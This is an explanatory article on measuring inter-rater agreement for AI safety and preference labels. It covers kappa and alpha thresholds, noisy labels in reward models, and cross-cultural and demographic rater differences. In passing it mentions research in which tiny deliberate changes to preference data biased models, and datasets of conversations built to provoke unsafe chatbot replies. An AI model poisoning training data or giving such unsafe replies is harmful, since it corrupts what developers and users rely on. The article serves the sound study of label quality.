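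### An experiment with bar lengths

In 2022, researchers tested the coefficients on data with known right answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, producing 9,950 pairs of judgements. The researchers repeatedly sampled from these to build 384 artificial rating sessions of 100 pairs each. They varied the number of categories from two to eight, the difficulty of the judgements, and the balance between the most common answers, from 50:50 to 99:1.

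The researchers had set the bar lengths so that people would guess only between the two longest, which let them estimate how much agreement came from guessing. Two people guessing between two options will agree on the wrong answer as often as on the right one, so the researchers took chance agreement to be twice the share of items both people got wrong. They called the remaining agreement true reliability.

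Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation (an r-squared of 0.84). The r-squared was 0.72 for AC1, 0.69 for S, and only 0.31 for pi, kappa and alpha. Percent agreement was too high by 13 percentage points on average, while pi, kappa and alpha were too low by more than 31 points. As the answers went from evenly balanced to a 99:1 split, those three coefficients fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, but true reliability barely changed.

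These results are good evidence that people who try to answer correctly guess much less than a literal reading of pi or kappa would suggest. Chance agreement in the experiment averaged 13%, whereas those formulas put it above 50%. However, the expected disagreement in alpha is the disagreement that would occur if labels were unrelated to the items, and using it as a baseline does not require assuming that raters guessed that often. The experiment therefore counts against reading a low alpha as evidence of guessing, but it does not refute the definition that Krippendorff defends.

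The definition of true reliability also favoured percent agreement. True reliability was the share of items on which both people were right minus the share on which both were wrong, and percent agreement is the sum of the same two shares. On average, both people were right on about 62% of items and wrong on 6.5%, which gives a true reliability of 55.5% and a percent agreement of 68.5%. Because the first share is so much larger than the second, the two measures will usually rise and fall together. Neither depends on how common each answer is if people's accuracy stays the same. A different benchmark, such as how well people identified the rare answer, could have favoured a different coefficient.

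The ranking may not carry over to harm labels. A bar has a measurable length, so two people who agree on the wrong answer have probably guessed. Two people who wrongly agree that a response is safe may have misread the policy in the same way, and the experimenters' method would count that as chance agreement. The participants also couldn't know which answers would be common, because the balance varied at random, whereas safety raters soon learn that most responses are harmless and may come to expect it. The researchers proposed a follow-up study of how such expectations affect raters, and acknowledged that visual judgements do not represent all tasks.

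Simulations have not settled the question either. Tian and colleagues describe three that reached different conclusions. Gwet's own simulation favoured AC1. Grant, Button and Snook compared coefficients with a measure of how well raters could distinguish true cases from false ones, and preferred Cohen's kappa and the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no variables. Xu and Lorber ranked the G-index first and AC1 second. Each team judged the coefficients by a different standard, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Tian and colleagues also object that these simulations treated raters as independent, although people who rate the same cases often make related judgements because of their training or features of the cases.

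### Two published examples

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark for Arabic language models. Two experts independently labelled 1,440 model responses for safety and for whether the model had refused to answer. They agreed more often about refusals, but Cohen's kappa was higher for safety. The first two rows of the table contain the published figures. The other rows follow from those figures if each question had two possible labels and one expert used each label as often as the other did.

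| | Safety | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85.83% | 90.83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Bennett's S | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Agreement on the rarer label | 84% | 72% |

The coefficients barely differ for safety, where the rarer label made up about 45% of the labels. They differ more for refusal, where the rarer label made up about 17%. According to S and AC1, the experts answered the refusal question more consistently than the safety question, but kappa reverses that ranking. This happens because the experts matched less often on the less common refusal label than on either safety label.

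The safety labels split almost evenly because Abdelnasser and colleagues chose responses so that automatic safety classifiers had flagged about half of them. They needed enough unsafe responses to test those classifiers. If only 10% of responses were unsafe, and the experts made independent mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe ones, the same 85.83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.48.

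Overall accuracy has the same weakness as percent agreement. PolyGuard, one of the classifiers, matched the experts' final labels on 59.0% of responses, slightly more than it would have matched by calling every response safe, but it caught only 6.7% of the unsafe ones.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, provide a more extreme case. Their benchmark tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preference only when the situation suits it. Two annotators independently checked 200 pairs of situations:

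| What the annotators judged | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the preference suits the situation | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Whether the preference is still valid | 100% | Undefined |
| Whether the request is natural and answerable | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Whether the pair is properly controlled | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Whether a suggested reply is acceptable | 87.72% | 0.728 |

Two annotators judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and every request was accepted by at least one of them. They therefore agreed on 391, or 97.75%, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance. AC1 would be 0.98, although agreement on the negative label is zero.

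Neither a kappa of −0.010 nor an AC1 of 0.98 summarises these labels well. The annotators may well have been right that nearly all the requests were fine, which is what Lu and colleagues needed to know about their materials. But the labels give no evidence that they could recognise a bad request. The kappa is also very unstable, because it depends on only nine negative judgements. If the six requests the second annotator marked negative had included the three the first marked negative, agreement would have risen only to 99.25%, but kappa would have been 0.66.

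Both annotators judged every preference valid. Expected agreement is then 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. To find out whether annotators can recognise invalid preferences or unnatural requests, a team would have to include some in the sample.

### Choosing a coefficient

The type of label and the way the team assigned raters to items considerably narrow the choice of coefficient. The options below are based on the properties James lists and on Artstein and Poesio's argument for pooled distributions.

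| Labels and raters | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two raters | Scott's pi or nominal alpha; Cohen's kappa if only these two raters matter |
| Unordered labels, the same number of raters on every item | Fleiss's kappa or nominal alpha |
| Missing labels, or different numbers of raters per item | Alpha |
| Ordered severity levels | Ordinal alpha, or weighted kappa for two raters |
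| Numerical scores with equal steps | Interval alpha |

AC1 and S can be useful alongside pi or alpha, especially for comparison with earlier work, but neither should replace them just because harm is rare. A team should choose its coefficient before calculating any. In the example with 1,000 responses, a team that tried them all and published the highest would report 0.96 instead of 0.31. A threshold for acceptable reliability is also meaningless unless it specifies the coefficient.

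No single coefficient shows how well raters agreed on the rare label, so a paper should also report agreement for each class. Tian and colleagues report that Feinstein and Cicchetti also recommended this, proposing that agreement on positive and negative decisions be published next to kappa. For two raters, agreement on "unsafe" is twice the number of items that both called unsafe, divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels. With more raters, a team can take each "unsafe" label, find the share of the other labels on that item that also say "unsafe", and average the results. Readers should compare this figure with the overall share of "unsafe" labels, which is the agreement chance would produce. Agreement of 50% on "unsafe" is far above chance if 3% of labels are "unsafe", but no better than chance if half of them are.

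Publishing the full table of counts is better still. For two raters and two labels, the table has four numbers, from which readers can calculate every coefficient here and see how many unsafe responses the result depends on. With more raters, the equivalent is the number of raters who chose each label on each item. Lu and colleagues published enough counts to show that their kappa of −0.010 came from nine scattered objections among 800 judgements.

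## How high is high enough for the use in hand?

A Cohen's kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" agreement on one widely used scale and falls below the minimum on another. Both scales come from research unrelated to training or testing AI models.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, introduced the verbal scale to describe one example consistently. In that example, two neurologists had sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that example. Values below zero are "poor". Above zero, the labels change every 0.2, from "slight" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect". Later authors kept the divisions but changed some of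 the labels. In Altman's version, which the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints beside the original, "slight" becomes "poor" and the top two labels become "good" and "very good".

The scale's labels make agreement sound better than it is. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, but the values of Cohen's kappa, 0.21 and 0.30, still count as "fair" on the scale.

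The stricter thresholds, 0.667 and 0.800, are Krippendorff's. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.8 to a remark in his 1980 textbook. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. The reason is that inconsistent coding weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first variable × reliability of second variable)

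Suppose the true correlation between an article's topic and its tone is 0.50. If coders label both with a reliability of 0.80, the correlation will appear as 0.40. With a reliability of 0.40, it will appear as 0.20. In a sample of 50 articles, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, so a study using the less reliable labels would usually miss the relationship.

Carletta brought these thresholds into computational linguistics in 1996. Values above 0.8 counted as good, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff was much more cautious about the lower figure, and that he later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his 2004 textbook, where 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions.

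Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that fixed thresholds can be too strict. Journals typically expect at least 0.6 and cite Landis and Koch, but projects that ask crowdworkers about toxicity usually get between 0.2 and 0.4, and those that compare users' preferences or satisfaction get between 0.3 and 0.5. Wong and colleagues would rather judge a figure against the agreement between raters from separate repetitions of the same project. The typical ranges for similar projects help show whether a team did its work as well as others have. But a low figure still means the labels are hard to reproduce, even if it is normal for the topic.

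Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only agreement values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality. They also know of useful datasets on the structure of conversations with values of about 0.7, and they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose.

### Why beating chance is not enough

With enough items, almost any agreement above chance is statistically significant, so the significance that some papers report doesn't show that agreement is high. If two raters label 1,000 prompts, each calling half of them harmful, and agree on 54%, Cohen's kappa is 0.08. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% only about 1% of the time, so the agreement is significant even though the raters disagree on 460 prompts.

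Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, wrote in 1960 that knowing only that it is above chance is trivial. Hayes and Krippendorff consider testing for better-than-chance agreement irrelevant to reliability, because what matters is how far the labels fall short of perfect agreement and whether their user can tolerate the shortfall.

A confidence interval helps show whether agreement is high enough for a given use. Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper ratings had an alpha of 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability of missing a requirement of 0.80 was about 95%, but the probability of missing one of 0.70 was only about 1%. The labels would therefore clearly be good enough for a use that requires 0.70, but probably not for one that requires 0.80.

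Hayes and Krippendorff's method of redrawing judgements from the data is called bootstrapping. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) gets much better intervals with a jackknife, which recalculates alpha with a small part of the data left out each time. Neither kind of interval allows for raters who consulted each other or for a badly chosen coefficient. For example, the newspaper ratings were on an ordered scale, and if Hayes and Krippendorff had treated them as unordered labels, alpha would have been 0.48, far outside the bootstrap interval.

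Small samples give wide intervals. If two raters agree on 90% of 100 items and use both labels equally often, Cohen's kappa is 0.80, with an interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to 0.76 to 0.84. When harm is rare, even 1,000 items may be too few. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with a kappa of 0.31, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.47 because only 50 responses received an "unsafe" label from at least one rater.

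### One rater or the average of several

Most agreement coefficients describe the reliability of a single rater's labels, but many datasets keep only the average of several. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that papers should then report the reliability of the average too. To show the difference, they twice repeated a well-known exercise in which people rated the similarity of two words from 1 to 10. Each repetition collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 when they compared one rating per word pair from each repetition, and 0.940 when they compared the averages of all 13.

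The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this increase. If r is the reliability of one rating, then:

reliability of an average of k ratings = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of five has 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. Reaching 0.80 takes six raters, or sixteen if one rater's reliability is only 0.20. For the word pairs, the formula predicts 0.95 for thirteen raters, close to the measured value.

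The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so one person's errors tend to cancel another's. If all the raters misread a rule in the same way, their errors don't cancel, and averaging more raters only reproduces the mistake more consistently. In Narayanan's study, experts and crowdworkers rated news summaries. Each group's average ratings were reliable, but the two sets of averages were almost unrelated.

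A reliable average can also hide a split between two groups. Suppose 40% of people rate jokes about religion 5 for harm and the other 60% rate them 1. The average for a large panel will be about 2.6 every time, although nobody chose 2 or 3. A dataset that keeps only averages would give these jokes nearly the same score as a response that everyone considers mildly harmful. The average also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of the panel rated the jokes 5 and 40% rated them 1, it would be 3.4.

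Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability for both single ratings and averages, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data people will use. They leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to averages. Readers should also check whether a paper's alpha is Krippendorff's or Cronbach's. Cronbach's alpha measures the consistency of an average or total across raters. It does not fall if one rater scores every item a point higher than another, so Hayes and Krippendorff reject it as a measure of agreement.

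### Two datasets with the same agreement

The Spearman-Brown formula works for averages but not for majority votes. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that gives the reliability of a majority vote on yes/no labels. The following example shows why one agreement figure is not enough to calculate that reliability.

In the first dataset, people split 84 to 16 on every item, so two raters agree on 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 73% of items. In the second, everyone agrees on 46% of items and people split evenly on the rest. Two raters therefore agree on all of the 46% and on half of the other 54%, which is also 73%. The two labels are equally common overall in each dataset.

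| | Every item splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, the rest split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa between two raters | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Reliability of the average of three raters | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa between majority votes of two panels of three | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Best possible match with a random rater | 84% | 73% |

Voting improves the first dataset considerably, because a panel of three will give the more common answer 93% of the time. It doesn't improve the second, where each label on a disputed item is effectively a coin toss. The majority of three tosses is as random as a single toss, so a new panel would reverse about half of those labels.

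The last row matters when a developer tests a model against single human labels. In the first dataset, a model that always gave the more common answer would match a randomly chosen rater on 84% of items. In the second, no model can do better than 73% (46% plus half of 54%). A model that scored 73% could therefore gain 11 more points on the first dataset and none on the second.

Five labels per item would show a team which kind of dataset it has, but two or three would not. With three raters per item, about 60% of items would be unanimous in both datasets. With five, 18% would split three to two in the first dataset and 34% in the second. A project that can't afford five labels for every item could collect them for a random sample.

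### Random and patterned disagreement in training

Training may tolerate much lower agreement than testing, depending on why people disagree. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulated data, because nobody knows the correct labels for real data. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five correct labels, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then simulated raters' mistakes in 200 versions of the labels, with Cohen's kappa between raters ranging from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the raters' labels and the correct ones.

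When the mistakes were random, the network learned the real relationship even when kappa was very low, because the mistakes contained no pattern to learn. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, since it was sometimes right where the test labels were wrong.

The results were very different when raters overused the least common label. The network learned this habit along with the real relationship, and because the test labels contained the same habit, the measured accuracy was higher than the true accuracy. Where the feature was a very strong predictor, this overestimate appeared only when kappa fell below about 0.55. For moderate and strong predictors, it appeared at values of kappa that researchers usually tolerate, and for a weak predictor it could appear even above 0.8.

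A safety team would have this problem if some of its raters marked every response that mentioned drugs as unsafe. A classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same, then score well on a test set labelled by the same people. Random mistakes would instead make a good classifier look bad. In the earlier example, 5% of items are harmful and raters mislabel 10%, so a rater who labels 1,000 responses will call 140 unsafe, of which only 45 are harmful. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 50 harmful responses. Measured against that rater's labels, it would seem to have missed 95 of 140 unsafe responses, or about two thirds.

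Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise teams to look for patterns in the disagreements. One of their tests takes only the items on which two raters disagreed and checks whether one rater's label predicts the other's. The test cannot work with only two labels, because whenever one rater said "safe", the other must have said "unsafe". For yes/no harm labels, a team can instead compare how often each rater says "unsafe", overall and by topic.

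Artstein and Poesio replied that measuring reliability is not meant to test whether a model can learn the labels, since a model can learn meaningless labels as long as they follow a pattern, such as the earlier rule about the word "bomb". The simulations show that low kappa alone is not a reason to discard training data, but they don't show that the labels measure what the team wants. For that, Artstein and Poesio still regard acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement.

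Disagreement in real datasets seems to be mostly systematic. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite several analyses that attribute most disagreement to causes such as ambiguity and context rather than carelessness. Their own tests, on labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses, suggest that disagreement is partly predictable. They chose items with more than three labels each to limit the effect of careless mistakes, so their data may contain fewer such mistakes than most datasets.

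### Noise in reward models

A reward model is a separate model that developers train to predict people's preferences. Researchers often test how well reward models cope with bad labels by reversing a fixed share of people's choices at random, a procedure that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard. This produces random errors, the kind that did the least harm in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, although the procedure is meant to represent subjective and contradictory judgements.

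*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how random training labels affect a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether such models pick the better response. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were. If two raters who would otherwise agree perfectly each answered a random half of the items without reading them, their Cohen's kappa would be about 0.25. By the usual thresholds, their labels would be worthless, yet training on labels with that much noise lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than nine percentage points.

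The same experiments included a systematic shift in the labels, which did even less harm, with accuracy staying between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones. Accuracy in the test's safety category stayed above 74% in every condition except the one with entirely random labels. The paper suggests that people's preferences about safety are clearer than their other preferences. That may be true, but a test made up mostly of clear-cut cases would give the same result, and it would reveal little about the cases on which raters disagree most.

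Some labeling patterns can damage a model even when they affect very few labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which deliberate changes to a tiny share of preference data biased the resulting models. Changes that small would barely alter an agreement coefficient.

Other recent papers also cast doubt on modelling disagreement as random error. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors, and the next stage of training amplifies them. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in one widely used preference dataset are noise, but such an estimate depends on counting one side of each disagreement as wrong.

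*CleanRM* (2026) describes people who value emotional validation or unobtrusive support, and who may therefore prefer a different response from the one the paper treats as truly better. Its method corrects for such "noise" with a small set of clean labels. This makes sense if the other raters made mistakes, but if they wanted something different from a chatbot, whoever chose the clean labels has decided whose preferences the model will learn.

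Developers may not notice the damage from noisy labels if they check only how well a model predicts new labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), annotators judged which of two preferences was stronger, and the researchers reversed up to half of these judgements at random. Reversing half leaves no information. One version of the model nevertheless became slightly more accurate on test data, while its responses won fewer comparisons. The researchers think the noise reduced overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise details of its training data.

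The tolerance for random errors may not extend to other kinds of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied models that learn from problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics competitions, and found no safe level of noise. Accuracy declined steadily as the share of wrong annotations rose, and 20–30% was enough to cause a measurable loss.

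No threshold for kappa or alpha can account for all of this. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta suggest simulating the kind and amount of disagreement a team suspects in its own data. For example, a team that thinks some raters favour longer responses could switch a share of the choices to the longer response, retrain the reward model, and see how much its scores change.

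## How can one test whether raters share a construct?

Suppose a team reports that its raters agreed on which responses were harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. If they agreed because they share a concept of harm, new raters should give similar labels under the same guidelines or a reworded version with the same meaning. The original raters should mostly repeat their labels if they see the items again months later. The labels should also relate to other measures as the concept implies. For example, toxicologists or psychiatrists should consider most of the responses labeled unsafe to be dangerous. If the raters agreed only because they settled their differences in a meeting, their labels might fail any of these tests.

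Even one new rater can show that agreement was limited to the original raters. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, a newcomer joined two experienced annotators and had an AC1 of only 0.08 and 0.11 with them, although the sample was small. A new pool of raters is a stronger test.

### Agreement within and between pools

Wong and colleagues devised a statistic for this test, which they call cross-replication reliability. A replication is a second labelling of the same items with something changed, such as the raters, the guidelines or the platform. Their coefficient, cross-kappa, compares only labels from different replications:

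cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / expected disagreement between pools)

Observed and expected disagreement are both averages over pairs of labels, with one label from each pool. Observed disagreement includes only pairs for the same item, while expected disagreement includes all pairs, whichever items they belong to. For unordered labels, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it counts as the square of the difference. If each pool supplies one unordered label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

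A low cross-kappa can mean that the pools have different concepts, or that raters disagree just as much inside each pool. Wong and colleagues separate these by dividing by the pools' internal reliability:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability within pool A × reliability within pool B)

A value near 1 means that the pools agree with each other about as well as their internal agreement allows. Two invented cases show why the division matters:

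| | Within pool A | Within pool B | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pools | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Less consistent pools | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The consistent pools could each report high agreement, but each is consistent about something different. When the pools are internally inconsistent, much of the disagreement between them is the same inconsistency found within each pool, so their concepts are probably closer. The cross-kappa of 0.30 is an equal problem in both cases for a developer who needs one pool's individual labels to match the other's.

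Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The videos, platform and labelling form were the same in each city, so the researchers attribute differences in the results to the raters.

| Emotion and cities | Within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
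| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other about contentment more than raters in either of the other two cities did, but they applied the label to different faces than those raters did. A team that had hired only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and no sign of a problem. Awe, by contrast, was hard for raters to recognise in every city, but what little agreement they reached carried over fairly well from Mexico City to Budapest.

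Normalised values are unstable when agreement within the pools is very low. For contemplation, reliability was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest, so a cross-kappa of 0.07 gave a normalised value of 0.90. A cross-kappa of 0.05 would have given about 0.64. Wong and colleagues left confidence intervals for future work.

The method can also check ordinary crowd labels. A team asks trusted raters to relabel a random sample of the data, with at least two raters per item, and compares the two groups. If crowd raters agree with each other much more than trusted raters do, Wong and colleagues suspect collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the concept. If reliability is similar in both groups, the normalised value shows whether they are judging the same thing. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers would have failed this test, because the corresponding correction raises the correlation between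 their coherence scores only from 0.04 to 0.05.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

Few safety datasets have enough raters per item to compare groups of people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that does. One part of it contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities, and each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

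The researchers counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of the 16 questions. Because errors add up across questions, a rater who wrongly answered yes to each question 1% of the time, independently, would be counted as judging about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Two raters can also agree that a conversation is unsafe when one objects to bias and the other to medical misinformation.

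The company's own safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label 34% of the time. In 30% of conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. For each conversation, one expert chose a label and a pool of five verified it. This procedure gives no estimate of how well experts agree when they work separately, which one would need to calculate a normalised cross-kappa between experts and crowd.

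Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for differences between demographic groups. They combined the 350 conversations with another 990, rated by a total of 252 people in the United States and India. They used a statistical model to estimate how readily each rater said "unsafe", how often each conversation received that label, and the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe", whereas East Asian women were less likely than White men to choose "unsafe".

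The published figures make it hard to tell how much these characteristics matter overall. A model using only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in labels. Adding demographic characteristics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. That rise understates the role of groups, because the first model's estimate of each rater's general strictness already includes any effect of their background on it. Demographics and phase alone accounted for 28%, but this figure overstates the role of groups because phase had the largest effect and partly reflects differences between conversations.

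In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues plausibly suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference. But when a conversation divides raters about evenly, groups this small would differ by that much by chance about one time in fifty, so a search through hundreds of conversations would find several such gaps.

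The ratings did pass one test of a shared construct. Experts had separately graded many of the conversations from benign to extreme, and raters of every ethnicity responded to these differences in severity. South Asian and Indigenous raters responded most strongly, although only ten raters were Indigenous.

Individuals within a group also differ a great deal. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, correlated each rater's labels with GPT-4's. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men. The spread within each group should have been much smaller if ethnicity and gender explained most of the differences. None of the ten groups differed significantly from a random set of raters of the same size, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out meaningful differences.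 Movva and colleagues also point out that DICES was released without its full rating guidelines, which makes it harder for another team to repeat the labelling.

*GRASP* (2023) checks whether a demographic group has its own standard by dividing agreement within the group by agreement between its members and other raters. For ten groups defined by region and either age or gender, the ratios ranged from 0.60 to 1.19. In one group of people aged 18 to 30, reliability was 0.063 among members and 0.100 with outsiders, a ratio of about 0.63, so members agreed less with each other than with outsiders. A difference between two groups' average ratings is therefore not enough to show that each group shares a concept of harm.

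### The same dialogues in Nigeria and India

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar tested whether raters from other countries would give the same labels. They took 1,095 short exchanges from DiaSafety, an English dataset whose raters were native English speakers, and had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabel them and give reasons. Fleiss's kappa was 0.19 among the Nigerians, 0.42 among the Indians and 0.32 among all six.

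These figures make it possible to estimate agreement between the countries. Six raters form 15 pairs, of which three are Nigerian, three Indian and nine mixed. If raters in both countries used the labels at similar rates, a kappa of 0.32 across all pairs implies about 0.33 for the mixed ones:

(15 × 0.32 − 3 × 0.19 − 3 × 0.42) / 9 = 0.33

A Nigerian rater and an Indian rater therefore agreed about as well as two raters from the same country did on average. The normalised value is about 1.2, which is higher than it could be if the raters within each country were interchangeable. With three raters per country, one unusual rater could have produced the low Nigerian figure. The data show no sign that raters in the two countries had different concepts of safety, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

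The new labels differed much more from the original ones. The number of exchanges labeled unsafe rose from 501 in the original dataset to 959 under the new majority labels. Of the original 501, 484 stayed unsafe and 17 became safe, while 475 other exchanges went from safe to unsafe. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, about 62 exchanges would have gone from unsafe to safe rather than 17, so the labels are related. Much of the difference seems to come from the new labels being stricter. The phi coefficient, a correlation between yes/no labels, was 0.25, but with these totals it could have reached only 0.35 even if all 501 had stayed unsafe.

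Ajayi and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, and the raters' comments partly support this explanation. The new raters objected when the chatbot said nothing against a user's offensive remark, which they considered implicit agreement. They also rejected medical suggestions even when the chatbot admitted to being unsure. But the two labelling projects also differed in other ways. Classifiers had assigned the original labels in two of the five categories, and people had checked only 200 of those labels. The new project counted a three-to-three tie as unsafe. It also required raters to justify their labels, which may have encouraged them to look for problems.

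The classifiers cannot be the main explanation, because the share of unsafe exchanges rose more in the three categories that people had originally labelled (from 49% to 95%) than in the other two (from 43% to 81%). To isolate the effect of country, a team would need to recruit new raters in Britain or the United States as well and give everyone the same instructions.

Ajayi and colleagues describe a larger comparison between countries, CREHate, in which people from the United States, Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa labelled the same posts for hate speech. Labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of posts, and pairs of countries differed on an average of 26%. The disagreements came partly from different readings of sarcasm and partly from personal views on divisive topics.

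### One label for several reasons

Raters who give the same label may still be judging different things. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and age to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Each person judged about 50 images, rating how harmful each one was and whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent. Raters also left 5,372 optional comments.

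Many comments gave reasons that the categories did not cover. Some raters found a distorted face disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign of pain, while others dismissed similar flaws as bad drawing. Some judged the prompt behind the image, although the instructions were to concentrate on the image itself. Raters also mentioned fear in comments on images they had not marked as harmful. A third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each, so the comments show what kinds of reasons people had but not how common each was.

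A team can test whether raters share a construct by asking for the main reason along with each label and calculating agreement on the reasons. If one rater calls an image harmful because it stereotypes an ethnic group and another because the hands have too many fingers, their matching labels raise the agreement statistic even though they don't share a construct. These raters would stop agreeing if the next image generator drew hands correctly.

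Raters also scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every group gave higher scores for others, but the gap varied. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Raters whose guidelines tell them only to judge whether an image is "harmful" could be answering either question.

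Wang and colleagues then tested whether the groups differed because people react more strongly to images of their own group. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and compared men with women again, then removed 200 images related to race or nationality and compared White raters with the rest. The differences barely changed, which counts against that explanation.

### Slips, unclear rules and differing values

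Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement that a majority vote treats alike, each of which needs a different response. Mistakes in understanding or carrying out the task call for training and quality control, and an unclear policy calls for better wording. If raters have different values, someone has to decide how to take them into account.

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's policy from the labels alone. They compile a list of features that might matter for safety, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot that changes the subject. A language model records which of these features each conversation contains. For each rater, a program then finds a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels, for example "unsafe if the user makes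 a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". A conversation counts as safe unless some rule applies. Comparing two raters' rules shows which features only one of them objects to.

Researchers tested the method by telling one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed this difference. In the two test datasets, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of the ordinary labels from five language models.

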